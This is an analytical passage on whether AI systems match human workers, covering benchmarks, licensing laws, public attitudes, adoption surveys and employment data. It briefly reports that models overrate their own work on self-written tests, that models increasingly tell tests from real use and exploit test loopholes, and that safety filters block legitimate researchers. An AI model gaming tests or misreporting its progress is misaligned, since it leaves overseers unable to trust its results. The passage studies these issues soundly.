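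Partial credit is more useful to a team that expects to finish the work itself, as long as it can find the mistakes. A company that wants to send the product straight to a customer needs to know the share of tasks that pass.

### Which work is untested

Several groups have checked which occupations the existing benchmarks cover. In October 2026, Mercor published a mapping of 29 benchmarks to US occupations. Mercor sells evaluation data and runs its own benchmarks, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps in coverage.

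*Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes another map, for which researchers used a language model to match more than 10,000 examples from 43 AI agent benchmarks to 5,806 computer-based work activities and 41 skills from the US government's occupational database. According to the project's page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, the benchmarks focus on programming, while 92.4% of employment is in other fields. Improvement on such benchmarks could therefore reveal a lot about how well AI agents do software engineering but very little about how well they do other jobs.

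Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own list of 55 fields. They found that GDPval covers 16 of them and the Remote Labor Index 14, and that 16 earlier benchmarks together miss 13. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, which is expected because the same team made both the benchmark and the list. A field counts as covered if it has a single task, which is too little to show that a system can do the work of that field.

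Some kinds of work are missing from all or most of these tests. The largest is physical work, such as fitting a boiler or lifting a patient, which none of the five tests includes. GDPval leaves out assignments that need personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require contact with the client or whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Sun and colleagues reject tasks without a checkable result. For example, they would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" but accept reproducing an existing game.

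These exclusions make the tests practical, but they probably favour AI systems. Many jobs routinely involve calming an angry customer, persuading a colleague to share a file, or making a decision that can't be judged until next year. Such tasks are hard to include in a test for the same reasons they are hard to automate.

### From winning tasks to doing a job

None of these scores measures Nilsson's fraction of jobs. Even a perfect score on GDPval wouldn't show that a system could do a whole occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency, so up to 40% of an occupation's work could fall outside the test.

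Rare catastrophic errors add up over a year of work, but a win rate alone doesn't reveal them, because it counts a loss over a small formatting flaw the same as a loss over fraud. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5's losing products, they rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 1.8% of all its products were catastrophic. A full-time year is about 250 assignments at seven hours each, so someone who gave them all to GPT-5 without checking its work could expect four or five catastrophic products. Newer models may well do better. The reviewers didn't rate the professionals' products in the same way, so there is no human rate for comparison.

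Workers also have to judge their own work before anyone else sees it. In Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, models wrote tests for their own software and used them to improve it. Claude Opus 4.8's software improved by 16.9 points on average on the model's own tests, but by 3.2 points on the researchers' hidden tests. A model that overestimates its progress will stop too early unless a person checks its work, and a comparison of finished products leaves out the time this checking takes.

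Jobs also change when AI takes over one of their tasks. Epoch AI, for example, now partly automates the basic charts that it dropped from its test. This changes somebody's work there, but no test of the model can predict whether the organisation will respond by hiring fewer people or publishing more charts, because that depends on its decisions.

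## Why capable systems may be kept out of use

An organisation has that choice only if the law lets it use the system and the developer is willing to supply it. Morris and colleagues think neither condition should affect whether a system counts as AGI. One of their principles for defining AGI is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". They would call a system AGI once it has shown that it can do the required tasks at the required level, even if nobody ever used it.

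Unlike OpenAI's charter, they don't tie AGI to economic value, partly because people may keep a capable system out of use for legal, ethical or social reasons. Suppose one country lets software renew prescriptions and its neighbour insists on a doctor. If AGI depended on the work AI actually does, the same system would be closer to AGI in the first country than in the second. A small change of wording avoids this. Requiring AI to be *capable* of replacing a certain share of workers, rather than to have replaced them, makes the definition about potential instead of deployment.

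Some definitions of AGI depend on deployment. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, mentions one that requires the world economy to grow by 10% a year. By that standard, slow reform of licensing laws could delay AGI for years without any change in the systems themselves. METR also lists regulatory barriers among the things that will determine AGI's effect on jobs.

One advantage of the growth standard is that a developer can't meet it by tuning a model to a test. Potential is harder to observe than growth because testers have to infer it from trials. Where the law prevents a realistic trial, a developer can claim a potential that nobody can check. Morris and colleagues also want AGI tests to use realistic tasks that people value, but such tests are hardest to arrange for work that the law reserves for people.

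### Asking experts about feasibility

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, uses a similar distinction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and asked about 39 tasks. They counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a suitable system in less than a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to build one.

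In a broader question, respondents were asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury. A machine might weigh evidence better than any juror, but a defendant entitled to a jury is entitled to other people's judgment. Without this exception, a single such role could prevent machines from ever accomplishing "every task".

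However, the exception has no clear boundary. One respondent might apply it to priests and therapists and another only to jurors, so they would be giving dates for different events.

Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about occupations instead of tasks, with the same instructions about feasibility and juries. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks but only by 2116 for all occupations, though the answers should have been similar because an occupation consists largely of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differed. Among other explanations, they suggest that people may have thought of occupations as including more physical work, or that some may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

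There is a little evidence against the adoption explanation. Before answering, the second group had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 people), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). Neither law nor the category that includes clergy and social workers made the top five. People thinking about adoption would probably have named more of the jobs that law and custom protect. But the researchers had just asked about the job of AI researcher, which may have led respondents to think of computing.

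AI Impacts found the same discrepancy in its next survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Only about 10% of the researchers invited took part, people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, and the forecasts were more than 18 months old when published. They are poor guides to when AI will reach either milestone, but a 56-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions is a reason to word surveys about parity carefully. Asking each respondent when AI could do the work and when employers will use it would show whether people distinguish between the two.

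### Legal limits

Many of the laws that limit AI were written for people, and in most cases no legislator considered whether AI was good enough for the work. Most countries let only licensed professionals prescribe medicines or represent clients in court. American states generally require a new lawyer to pass an exam and a character check, and a model that got full marks in the exam still couldn't apply for the licence.

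In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that restricts the use of AI in therapy, regardless of how well a system performs. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork and other support, but AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make its own therapeutic decisions, or produce treatment plans without a licensed professional's review and approval.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide whom to dismiss, to design them so that people can oversee them in use and override or stop them. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems are among the last to take effect. An overseer doesn't necessarily have to approve every decision, so one person might supervise a great many decisions. The Illinois rule on treatment plans leaves much less room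 for this, because a professional has to approve each plan.

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between jobs that people keep because AI isn't yet good enough and those they keep because of regulation. Its examples of regulation are the signature on a statutory audit and the requirement that a driver have "effective control" of a vehicle. AI tools are taking over much of the routine bookkeeping that comes before the signature, leaving the accountant largely to check the result and sign it.

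Ravindran and colleagues list courtroom advocacy under work that AI can't yet do well, though they recognise that a job can belong to several of their categories at once. India also reserves most of this work for licensed advocates, so a better model would still face a legal obstacle. The absence of AI systems from court therefore doesn't show whether they could argue a case well.

### Work that people want kept human

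Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate two reasons for opposing AI at work: doubts about its performance and the belief that using it is wrong in principle. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarises their 2025 survey of 2,357 American adults. Participants rated occupations from a list of 940, judging each one first with the AI available at the time and then with an imagined AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost.

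Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. For another 12%, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, people rejected automation however good the AI was. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, lists some of the moral repugnance scores, on a scale from 1 to 7. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86 and administrative law judges 5.62, while transportation planners scored 2.38 and file clerks 2.17.

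The broad contrast between clergy and file clerks is convincing, but the exact ranking of occupations isn't. The study collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average for an occupation is uncertain by about 0.6 points either way. That is more than the difference between clergy and professional athletes, who scored 5.52. The athletes' score is also hard to interpret, because some people may think it wrong to replace athletes with machines, while others may see no point in watching machines compete.

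Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is. Their headline figures don't quite show this. The share of occupations that the public did not support automating fell from 70% before the imagined improvement to 42% after it. Better performance therefore removed 28 of the 70 points, or 40% of the resistance. If the 12% of occupations that are off-limits are all among the 42%, people neither accepted automation nor ruled it out on principle for the other 30%. Opposition may have weakened for many of these occupations without disappearing. Some participants may also have worried about unemployment, or not believed that AI could be so good.

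The imagined improvement is still the best feature of the study, because it lets people change their minds. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measures principled opposition with three statements, including that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. Someone could agree with that one because they object to any machine deciding who dies, or because they expect such weapons to kill too many civilians. *Beyond Killer Robots* acknowledges that measuring the second kind of opposition would require questions that vary the weapons' expected performance or the harm to civilians.

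Public opinion keeps a system out of use only through legislators, customers and employers, who don't always follow it. The Illinois law on therapy, for example, exempts religious counselling, although clergy come first on the list of repugnance scores. Legislators may have wanted to avoid regulating religion. Wider use of AI also doesn't necessarily make people want it in charge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of American adults have used a major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024, but that Americans still prefer that people make consequential decisions.

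Ethics can also be a reason to use machines. Ravindran and colleagues describe robots that clean manholes and sewers in Chennai, work they consider too dangerous and degrading for people. It might be right to use a robot for this work even if it cleaned less well than a person.

### Developers' own decisions

Developers sometimes restrict a system because it may be too capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 but said it hadn't established whether the model needed them.

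Such safeguards can also stop legitimate work. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes block a vaccine researcher, which is why safety filters lowered some models' scores on GDPx, the simulated-workplace test. Measuring what a model can do requires turning the filter off, which usually only the developer can arrange, but an employer choosing a product needs results with it on. Publishing both sets of results would keep readers from mistaking a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

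Developers can lift these limits faster than a legislature can repeal a law. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to produce deceptive text. It released smaller versions first and then the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then OpenAI was less worried about what people would do with the model, though the model was no more accurate than it had been in February.

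Some decisions to keep capable systems out of use may become harder to reverse. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most such commitments are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of the practices legal requirements.

### Two kinds of rule

To work out what a limit on a system's use indicates about its ability, a reader can ask whether the limit would still apply if the system proved better than the people who do the work now. Some rules would then allow its use, while others would still require a person.

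The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would have given developers with good enough evidence a way to get permission for an AI system to prescribe medicines. The system could qualify if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration approved, cleared or authorised it. Evidence of accuracy would not remove the requirement for a person to sign an audit in India, because a person has to take responsibility for the accounts even if the software never makes a mistake.

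| Limit | Could evidence of better performance end it? |
|---|---|
| Prescribing, as proposed in the Healthy Technology Act | Yes, with state authorisation and the federal regulator's agreement |
| Public doubts about automating clerical work | Largely, according to Friis and Riley |
| Developers' safeguards against weapons misuse | Only evidence that the danger is small or under control, since greater skill may increase it |
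| Therapy in Illinois | Not under the present wording, but legislators could be persuaded to change it |
| Oversight in the EU AI Act | It could reduce the amount of oversight, but a person must still be able to step in |
| Statutory audit signature in India | No |
| Public objections to AI clergy and childcare workers | No, according to Friis and Riley |
| Jury service | No |

The middle rows are difficult because the wording of a rule and the reason for it can support different conclusions. The Illinois law has no accuracy threshold, so as written it requires a licensed person however capable the system is. But one of its stated purposes is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. If a system were safer than most therapists, that reason would weaken, though legislators might still want clients to have a human therapist. The EU requires oversight in proportion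 to the risk, which can allow lighter supervision of a reliable system but still requires some.

Ravindran and colleagues put law, accountability and the cost of errors in one category. The cost of errors falls as a system improves, but the need for someone to be accountable may not, so a forecast of which jobs will open up to AI should treat the two separately.

Satisfying even a rule of the first kind may take a lot of evidence. Suppose doctors make a serious error in one prescription out of 1,000. A system would have to write about 3,000 prescriptions in a row without a serious error before testers could be 95% confident that its error rate was lower, assuming errors are independent. With even one error, it would need more. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so good results before release may be less reliable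 for predicting behaviour afterwards. Regulators can get better evidence from supervised trials, if the rules allow any.

### Whether permission is part of the job

Distinguishing potential from deployment may seem to make parity too easy to reach. A nurse's job includes giving medicines safely, obeying the law and answering for mistakes. If a hospital can't responsibly put a system on a ward, it seems odd to say that the system does the job as well as a nurse and merely lacks permission. On this view, a system that can't be deployed hasn't reached parity. Ravindran and colleagues make the related point that anyone studying AI's effect on jobs must ask what organisations can responsibly and lawfully delegate to it, as well as what it can automate.

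The objection is right about safety. A system that matches pharmacists on 99 prescriptions but orders a fatal dose on the hundredth has not reached parity with them. Morris and colleagues should agree, because they require a general system to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for clarification or help. A system that carries on when it should call a doctor lacks the second ability. If a regulator bars it from hospital wards for that reason, the system has also failed to reach parity by their standard.

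A ban on an AI system doesn't prove that the system falls short of human parity. The regulator may have tested the system and found it dangerous, or it may not have tested it, which leaves parity unproven. The regulator may also be slow. If a sound trial shows that a medical system makes fewer serious errors than doctors, and approval takes another two years, the approval itself doesn't make the system any better.

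"Lawfully" can refer to how a job is done or to who is allowed to do it. A good nurse keeps patients' records confidential and refuses to give a drug without a valid prescription. Testers can check whether a system does the same, and a system that doesn't is worse at the job. But the law also determines who may work as a nurse. An experienced surgeon who moves abroad may be unable to operate until the new country recognises her qualifications, even though she is as skilled as before. Her missing licence is poor evidence that local surgeons are better. The same is true of a system's missing licence if the law would refuse it one regardless of its performance.

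Accountability, too, is only partly a matter of capability. A system can keep a clear record of what it did, explain its decisions and report its own mistakes, and a comparison with people should test all of these. But it can't lose a professional licence or go to prison. An auditor's signature reassures investors partly because she has something to lose if the accounts are false, and getting better at accounting won't give software anything to lose. A legislature could make the developer liable instead, as manufacturers often are for faulty products, but that would change who is responsible without making the system better at auditing.

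So for rules of the second kind, the objection fails as an argument about capability. It is still a strong argument about economic parity, because an employer has to pay for the person the law requires. By GDPval's average times for doing an assignment and for checking a model's version, even a perfect model would save only about 72% of a professional's time if the law required a person to check every product in full. The saving would be about 96% if the employer could safely check one product in ten, which a rule that relaxes as a system proves reliable would allow.

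Jurors and clergy are a different case, because being human is part of the job. A system might reach more accurate verdicts than juries do, which researchers could test on old cases where the truth later came out, but it could not give the defendant the judgment of fellow citizens. Anyone who claims that AI has reached parity with jurors must therefore say whether the task is to reach the right verdict or to serve on a jury, since no improvement in the system could bring it to parity on the second task.

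## Reading adoption and employment figures

A task shows up as automated in an adoption survey only if an AI system can do it, the rules allow it, and someone finds the system worth adopting. AI's share of jury work would be zero even if an AI system could reach more accurate verdicts than people, because jurors must be human. A low adoption figure means at least one of these conditions often fails, but it doesn't show which one.

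Adoption doesn't prove parity either, because a firm may choose a worse system that costs less. Suppose a company's staff answer customer emails for $5 each and solve 95% of the problems, while a chatbot costs $0.50 per email and solves 85%. If each unsolved problem costs the company $20 in refunds and lost business, the average total cost per email is $6 with staff (5 + 0.05 × 20) and $3.50 with the chatbot (0.50 + 0.15 × 20). The company saves money by switching, although the chatbot fails three times as often. A bank with the same success rates and costs per email, but where each unsolved problem costs $100, would keep its staff, because the totals would be $10 with staff and $15.50 with the chatbot.

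### From an adoption figure to a range

An adoption figure can still put bounds on an estimate of what AI can do. Suppose an economy pays 100 units of wages. AI does work worth 12 units on its own, and the law reserves work worth 38 units for people. The law allows AI to do the other 50 units of work, but nobody uses it for them. Tests show it does worse than people on 20 of those 50.

| Work | Wage units | AI's ability |
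|---|---|---|
| AI does it alone | 12 | Parity, if use counts as parity |
| The law reserves it for people | 38 | Unknown |
| Permitted but unused, with test results | 20 | Worse than people |
| Permitted but unused, without test results | 30 | Unknown |

The lower bound on AI's capability is the amount of work with evidence of parity, and the upper bound is 100 minus the amount with evidence of failure. If use counts as parity, AI could match people on work worth anywhere from 12 to 80 units. A headline that AI can do 12% of the economy's work would therefore give only the lower bound.

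AI does 12 of the 62 units of work that the rules permit it to do, or 19%. That share isn't a reliable estimate of how much of the reserved work it could do, because lawmakers didn't choose the 38 reserved units at random. Those units might include surgery, which is probably harder for AI than most permitted work, and repeat prescriptions, which are probably easier.

Suppose researchers then test AI on the reserved work and find parity on 30 units and failure on 8. The range narrows to between 42 (12 + 30) and 72 (80 − 8). AI still does only 12 units of work, so an adoption survey would show no change. All the remaining uncertainty comes from the 30 units of permitted work that nobody has tested.

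If use doesn't count as parity, the 12 units in use need testing as well, and the range is 30 to 72. Adoption can also rise without any progress in AI. If the legislature opened to AI ten of the 30 reserved units on which it had matched people, and employers switched at once, the adoption figure would rise from 12 to 22 with the same system.

### Observed exposure

Researchers have tried to measure the gap between possible and actual use of AI. Most start from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combine such estimates with records of how people use Claude from Anthropic, their employer, to produce a measure they call "observed exposure".

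The estimates come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 had human annotators and GPT-4 rate tasks from the US government's occupational database. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if it scores above zero and people use Claude for it often enough at work. They give fully automated use full weight and use that assists a person half weight, then average across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

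For computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure is 94% and the observed one is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest coverage of any single occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, have no coverage.

The 61-point gap in computer work doesn't measure what AI could do as well as people but isn't doing. A task can score 1 even if a person has to supervise throughout, as long as it takes half the time with AI. The ratings are also old and assume a model that can read at most 2,000 words and has no access to recent facts, so they may well understate what current models can do.

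The observed figure is based on Claude's records, so it leaves out people who use a rival chatbot or specialised software for lawyers or doctors. Assistance also gets half weight, so an occupation whose workers used Claude for every task, but always as an assistant, would score only 50%. Part of the gap could therefore remain even if everyone adopted AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory's best example is "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies", which has the maximum theoretical rating. They had not seen Claude do this work, though they think the rating is right and a language model could speed it up. The obvious explanation is that a prescriber has to authorise the refill, but Claude may also lack access to the clinic's records, the clinic may already use other software, or the doctor may spend as long checking a draft as writing one. The absence of use fits all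 of these explanations, so it doesn't show whether Claude can match a person at the task. The rating doesn't show this either, because speeding up the paperwork is different from judging whether the patient should still be taking the drug.

About 97% of Claude's use was for tasks with a rating above zero, which suggests that the ratings are good at identifying work for which people find AI useful. The figure is much weaker evidence about the highly rated tasks that people don't bring to Claude, which make up the gap between ratings and use.

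### An index of delegable tasks

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, try to separate ability from permission. They ask how much of a task a worker could hand over to an AI agent, a system that can use software and carry out several steps by itself. Their index covers 18,796 tasks and has four levels:

- The agent has no meaningful role.
- The agent assists a person, who does the task.
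- The agent does substantial parts of the task, but a person must do at least one essential step or review the work.
- The agent completes the task to the standard of a competent worker.

Under the instructions, raters judge what is technically feasible, ignoring what employers do and what the law allows. They then note separately whether any of four barriers applies. The task may need physical presence, depend on personal trust, or require access to systems and data that an agent would not normally have. The fourth barrier is accountability, where law, a licence or professional liability requires a person to do or sign the work.

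Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that agents could take over at least part of the work for 35.2% of task time in world employment, and all of it for 2.5%. Accountability is a barrier to 44.8% of the work of professionals, weighted by how important and frequent the tasks are, but to only 10.8% of clerical work. These percentages don't show how much work agents could take over if the law changed, because one task can face several barriers. A contract might need a lawyer's signature and also depend on documents that the agent can't access. A more useful figure, which someone could calculate from the public ratings, would be the share of work that AI could complete and for which accountability is the only barrier.

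Even then, the index may not cleanly separate law from ability. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño illustrate the index with a radiology report, which they place below full delegation because a licensed radiologist must read the images and sign. By their own instructions, the signature should affect the accountability barrier but not the level. If the raters reasoned the same way, the 2.5% already includes some legal limits.

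The raters were two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When they disagreed, the lower level counted. The share of work rated at least partly delegable would be 35.3% using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% using Haiku's. The ratings also varied with the wording of the instructions. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet rated 37.6% as at least partly delegable under neutral instructions and 56.8% when the instructions described it as a coding agent with tools.

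A group led by Jiménez Londoño, with help from students, rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. They chose the same level as the models on 71% and were more generous overall. They thought an agent could fully complete 50 of the tasks, but the models rated 42 of these as needing a person to do a step or check the result. The main disagreement is therefore whether a person needs to check the result, and the 2.5% figure depends heavily on the answer.

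Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe their index as an upper limit on delegation. Unlike the upper limit of 80 units above, it doesn't rest on tests that AI failed. Nobody had an agent attempt the 18,796 tasks, so the true share could be higher if the models are too cautious about their own abilities.

### Technical and feasible ratings

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had three language models rate the same work in two ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 first split 19,281 tasks into 99,157 smaller steps. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then estimated how much time AI could save on each step and judged whether AI could complete it alone to a professional standard. Each model answered once for the technology by itself and once allowing for cost, regulation and the readiness of a typical employer. The models also judged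 whether people keep an advantage over AI on each step.

The exposure score is the average of the time saved, the share of work AI could complete alone, and the share on which people have no advantage. For AI agents, it is 55.4 out of 100 without the practical constraints and 43.6 with them. The models rated human advantage only once, so the 11.8-point difference comes entirely from the other two ratings, which must have fallen by about 18 points on average (11.8 × 3 ÷ 2).

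The 11.8-point difference combines the effects of law, cost and employers' readiness, and it leaves out some legal limits because the higher score already reflects them. Before giving either answer, the models read a description of agents which states that AI can't replace tasks that require a professional licence or legal authority. The question about human advantage also counts a legal requirement for a person as an advantage. An agent that prepared flawless accounts could therefore lose points in the higher, supposedly technical score because it can't sign them.

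Preparing a tax return is one example of a rated task. With practical constraints included, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated four of the six steps, including calculating the tax and entering the data, as ones an agent could complete alone. These four steps take 80% of the time. The other two are talking to the client (12%) and authorising the return (8%). But the same model estimated that an agent would save only 55% of the time on the whole return. It rated gathering and reviewing documents as work an agent could do alone, but estimated that this would save only half the time. The estimate may allow for checking, or the model may have treated the two questions separately, without reconciling its answers.

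The three models ranked occupations in much the same order, with correlations above 0.9. This agreement supports using the scores to compare occupations, but it is weaker evidence for the size of the gap between the technical and feasible ratings, because the models' ratings could reflect the same mistakes about regulation.

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) builds practical limits into its automation score. Four language models rated 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the harm an error could cause, and 31 experts checked 100 of them. A formula caps the score at 0.3 out of 1 if an error could bring serious litigation, and sets it to zero if an error could injure or kill someone. These rules may be a sensible guess about what companies will risk. However, a system that made no errors would still score zero on a dangerous activity, so the low scores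 for such work follow from the formula and are not evidence about the system's ability.

### Surveys of workers and firms

Surveys record whether people use AI, so they don't rely on a model's estimate of what it could do. Dominski and colleagues compare their scores with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks American workers whether they use generative AI at work. Across the 143 occupations with enough respondents, the share who did averaged 45% and ranged from 5% to 87%. Among computer programmers it was 81%.

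An adoption rate measures how many workers use AI, not how much of their work it does. The survey's 81% rate for programmers counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who has handed over most of the job. The survey also found that 35% of workers in a group of food-service jobs, which includes dining-room attendants, use AI. This group had the smallest increase in exposure of any occupation, since AI can't clear tables. The workers may be using it for messages or schedules.

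The US Census Bureau's adoption series is based on a survey of businesses, so it measures the share of *firms* that use AI. If 20 of 100 equally large firms use AI, and it does 5% of the paid work in each, adoption is 20% but AI does only 1% of all the paid work. Adoption could also stay at 20% for a year while those 20 firms automated half their work. The series is useful for tracking the spread of AI, as long as the figures compared come from the same wording of the survey question. It can't be used to find the 12 units in the example above, because that requires knowing how much work AI does without people.

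### Hiring and unemployment

Employment figures reflect AI's capability less directly than adoption figures do, because they also depend on demand for the work. Suppose AI saves each of ten clerks a tenth of their time. If the amount of work stays the same, the firm needs only nine clerks, even though AI can't do any one clerk's job. If lower costs bring in about 11% more work, the firm still needs ten. Jobs can therefore disappear without AI reaching parity, or survive a large improvement in AI.

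Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of American workers with unemployment among those with no observed exposure. They found no clear difference in the trends since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point, so they could have missed a smaller effect, but not mass replacement. If every worker in the most exposed tenth had lost their job, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would have risen from 3% to 43%.

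The clearest changes are among young workers. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in occupations exposed to AI was 14% lower than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. Dominski and colleagues, whose data run to June 2026, compared occupations by how much their exposure had risen as AI advanced from simple machine learning to agents. An additional rise of 12 points was associated with about 8% fewer workers under 30 over three years. Total employment showed no significant change.

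The decline was concentrated among young people without a college degree, and most of it came from office and customer-service work. Technical occupations contributed little, although AI's capabilities had advanced most there. If job losses closely tracked capability, programmers should have been among the first affected. They may have kept their jobs because cheaper programming increased demand for software, or because firms need skilled people to supervise the AI.

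Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline. They found no similar pattern before generative AI, which makes a long-running trend a less likely explanation. But exposed jobs can often be done from home, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated decline by up to half. Other researchers have found little effect on young workers in the Nordic countries. The evidence is good enough to take a possible early effect on hiring seriously, but it is a poor basis for claiming parity.

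### More code, but fewer extra releases

Software is a useful case because nobody needs a licence to write a program or publish an app. If large gains in coding don't become equally large gains in finished software, professional licensing can't be the main reason.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with records of their AI use. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, and counted their commits, which are saved batches of changes. Tools that suggest the next few words of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative effect was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

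The gains were much smaller at later stages of development. Commits rose 180%, while projects rose 50% and releases rose 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not increase. Commits are also an imperfect measure of work, since an agent might save its changes in smaller batches than a person would.

Demirer and colleagues think that human bottlenecks explain the pattern. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what doesn't work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple formula with this elasticity shows how strong the effect can be. Let *A* be AI's contribution and *H* human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important. Output is then

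[½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³]^(−1/3).

If *A* rises to 2.8 (an increase of 180%) and *H* stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited help from AI, it would rise by no more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but with an elasticity this low, releases could rise only modestly even if AI is extremely good at writing code.

*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the data page for a study of 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes about 29% of Python functions in the United States but has increased code contributions by only 3.6%. Some of that AI-written code presumably replaced code that developers would have written themselves in about the same time.

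### Why firms may be slow to adopt AI

Bottlenecks like these are one reason firms may not adopt AI where the law permits it. A system may also be too unreliable or too expensive, or the firm may not have reorganised its work around it yet. These explanations imply that different changes would raise adoption, so a reader can sometimes tell them apart by watching which changes do.

| Explanation | What should increase adoption or output |
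|---|---|
| The law reserves the work for people | A change in the law, with the same system at the same price |
| The system is unreliable | Fewer or less serious errors |
| The system costs too much | A lower price, or higher wages for the people who do the work |
| Firms are slow to reorganise | Time, training and connections to the firm's own software |
| AI can't speed up a necessary step | More people at that step, or a new way of organising it |

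Unreliability is a strong candidate for long or complicated work, since even the best systems fail most of the complete freelance projects in tests.

The evidence for slow reorganisation comes mainly from the index by Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño. In the models' assessments of office occupations, lack of access to systems, data or places was a more common barrier than accountability, applying to 64.2% of professionals' work and 74.0% of managers'. An employer can often fix this by connecting the agent to the company's files, which takes time and money but no new law. Some of these barriers may still be legal, for example if privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing its records.

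The effect of cost is harder to judge. If AI were too expensive compared with local wages, people in poorer countries should use it less than their mix of jobs would suggest. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no such shortfall in middle-income countries, though they had expected one. Across 101 countries, use of Claude closely followed the share of delegable work, with a correlation of 0.86. But a conversation with Claude can cost far less than having an agent do a long job, so this is only weak evidence that cost doesn't hold back full automation.

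The best way to isolate the effect of law is to compare places with different rules. Suppose the same system is on sale at the same price in two similar countries, and only one reserves a task for people. If AI does 5% of the task where the law permits it and none where the law forbids it, the ban accounts for about five percentage points of the non-use. The rest must have another explanation, because it persists without the ban. The comparison could still understate the effect of law if bans in many countries have discouraged developers from building a better system for the task.

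## Testing where a human must stay in charge

Testers can study a system that law or ethics keeps under human control in five ways. They can try it on past cases, run it silently beside staff, put it in a randomised trial in which people sign off its work, get a legal waiver for a pilot, or compare places with different rules. Past cases generally give the weakest evidence about real use, while waivers and changes in the law allow the most realistic tests. A randomised trial is the best way to show that AI caused a difference, but if a doctor signs off every case, the trial can't show what the AI would have done alone.

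### Past cases and silent running

Breast screening suits tests on past cases because clinics keep old mammograms and researchers can find out which women later had cancer. Researchers can compare a system's answers with these outcomes and with what radiologists decided at the time. Nobody's treatment changes, so the main ethical limits concern the use of medical records.

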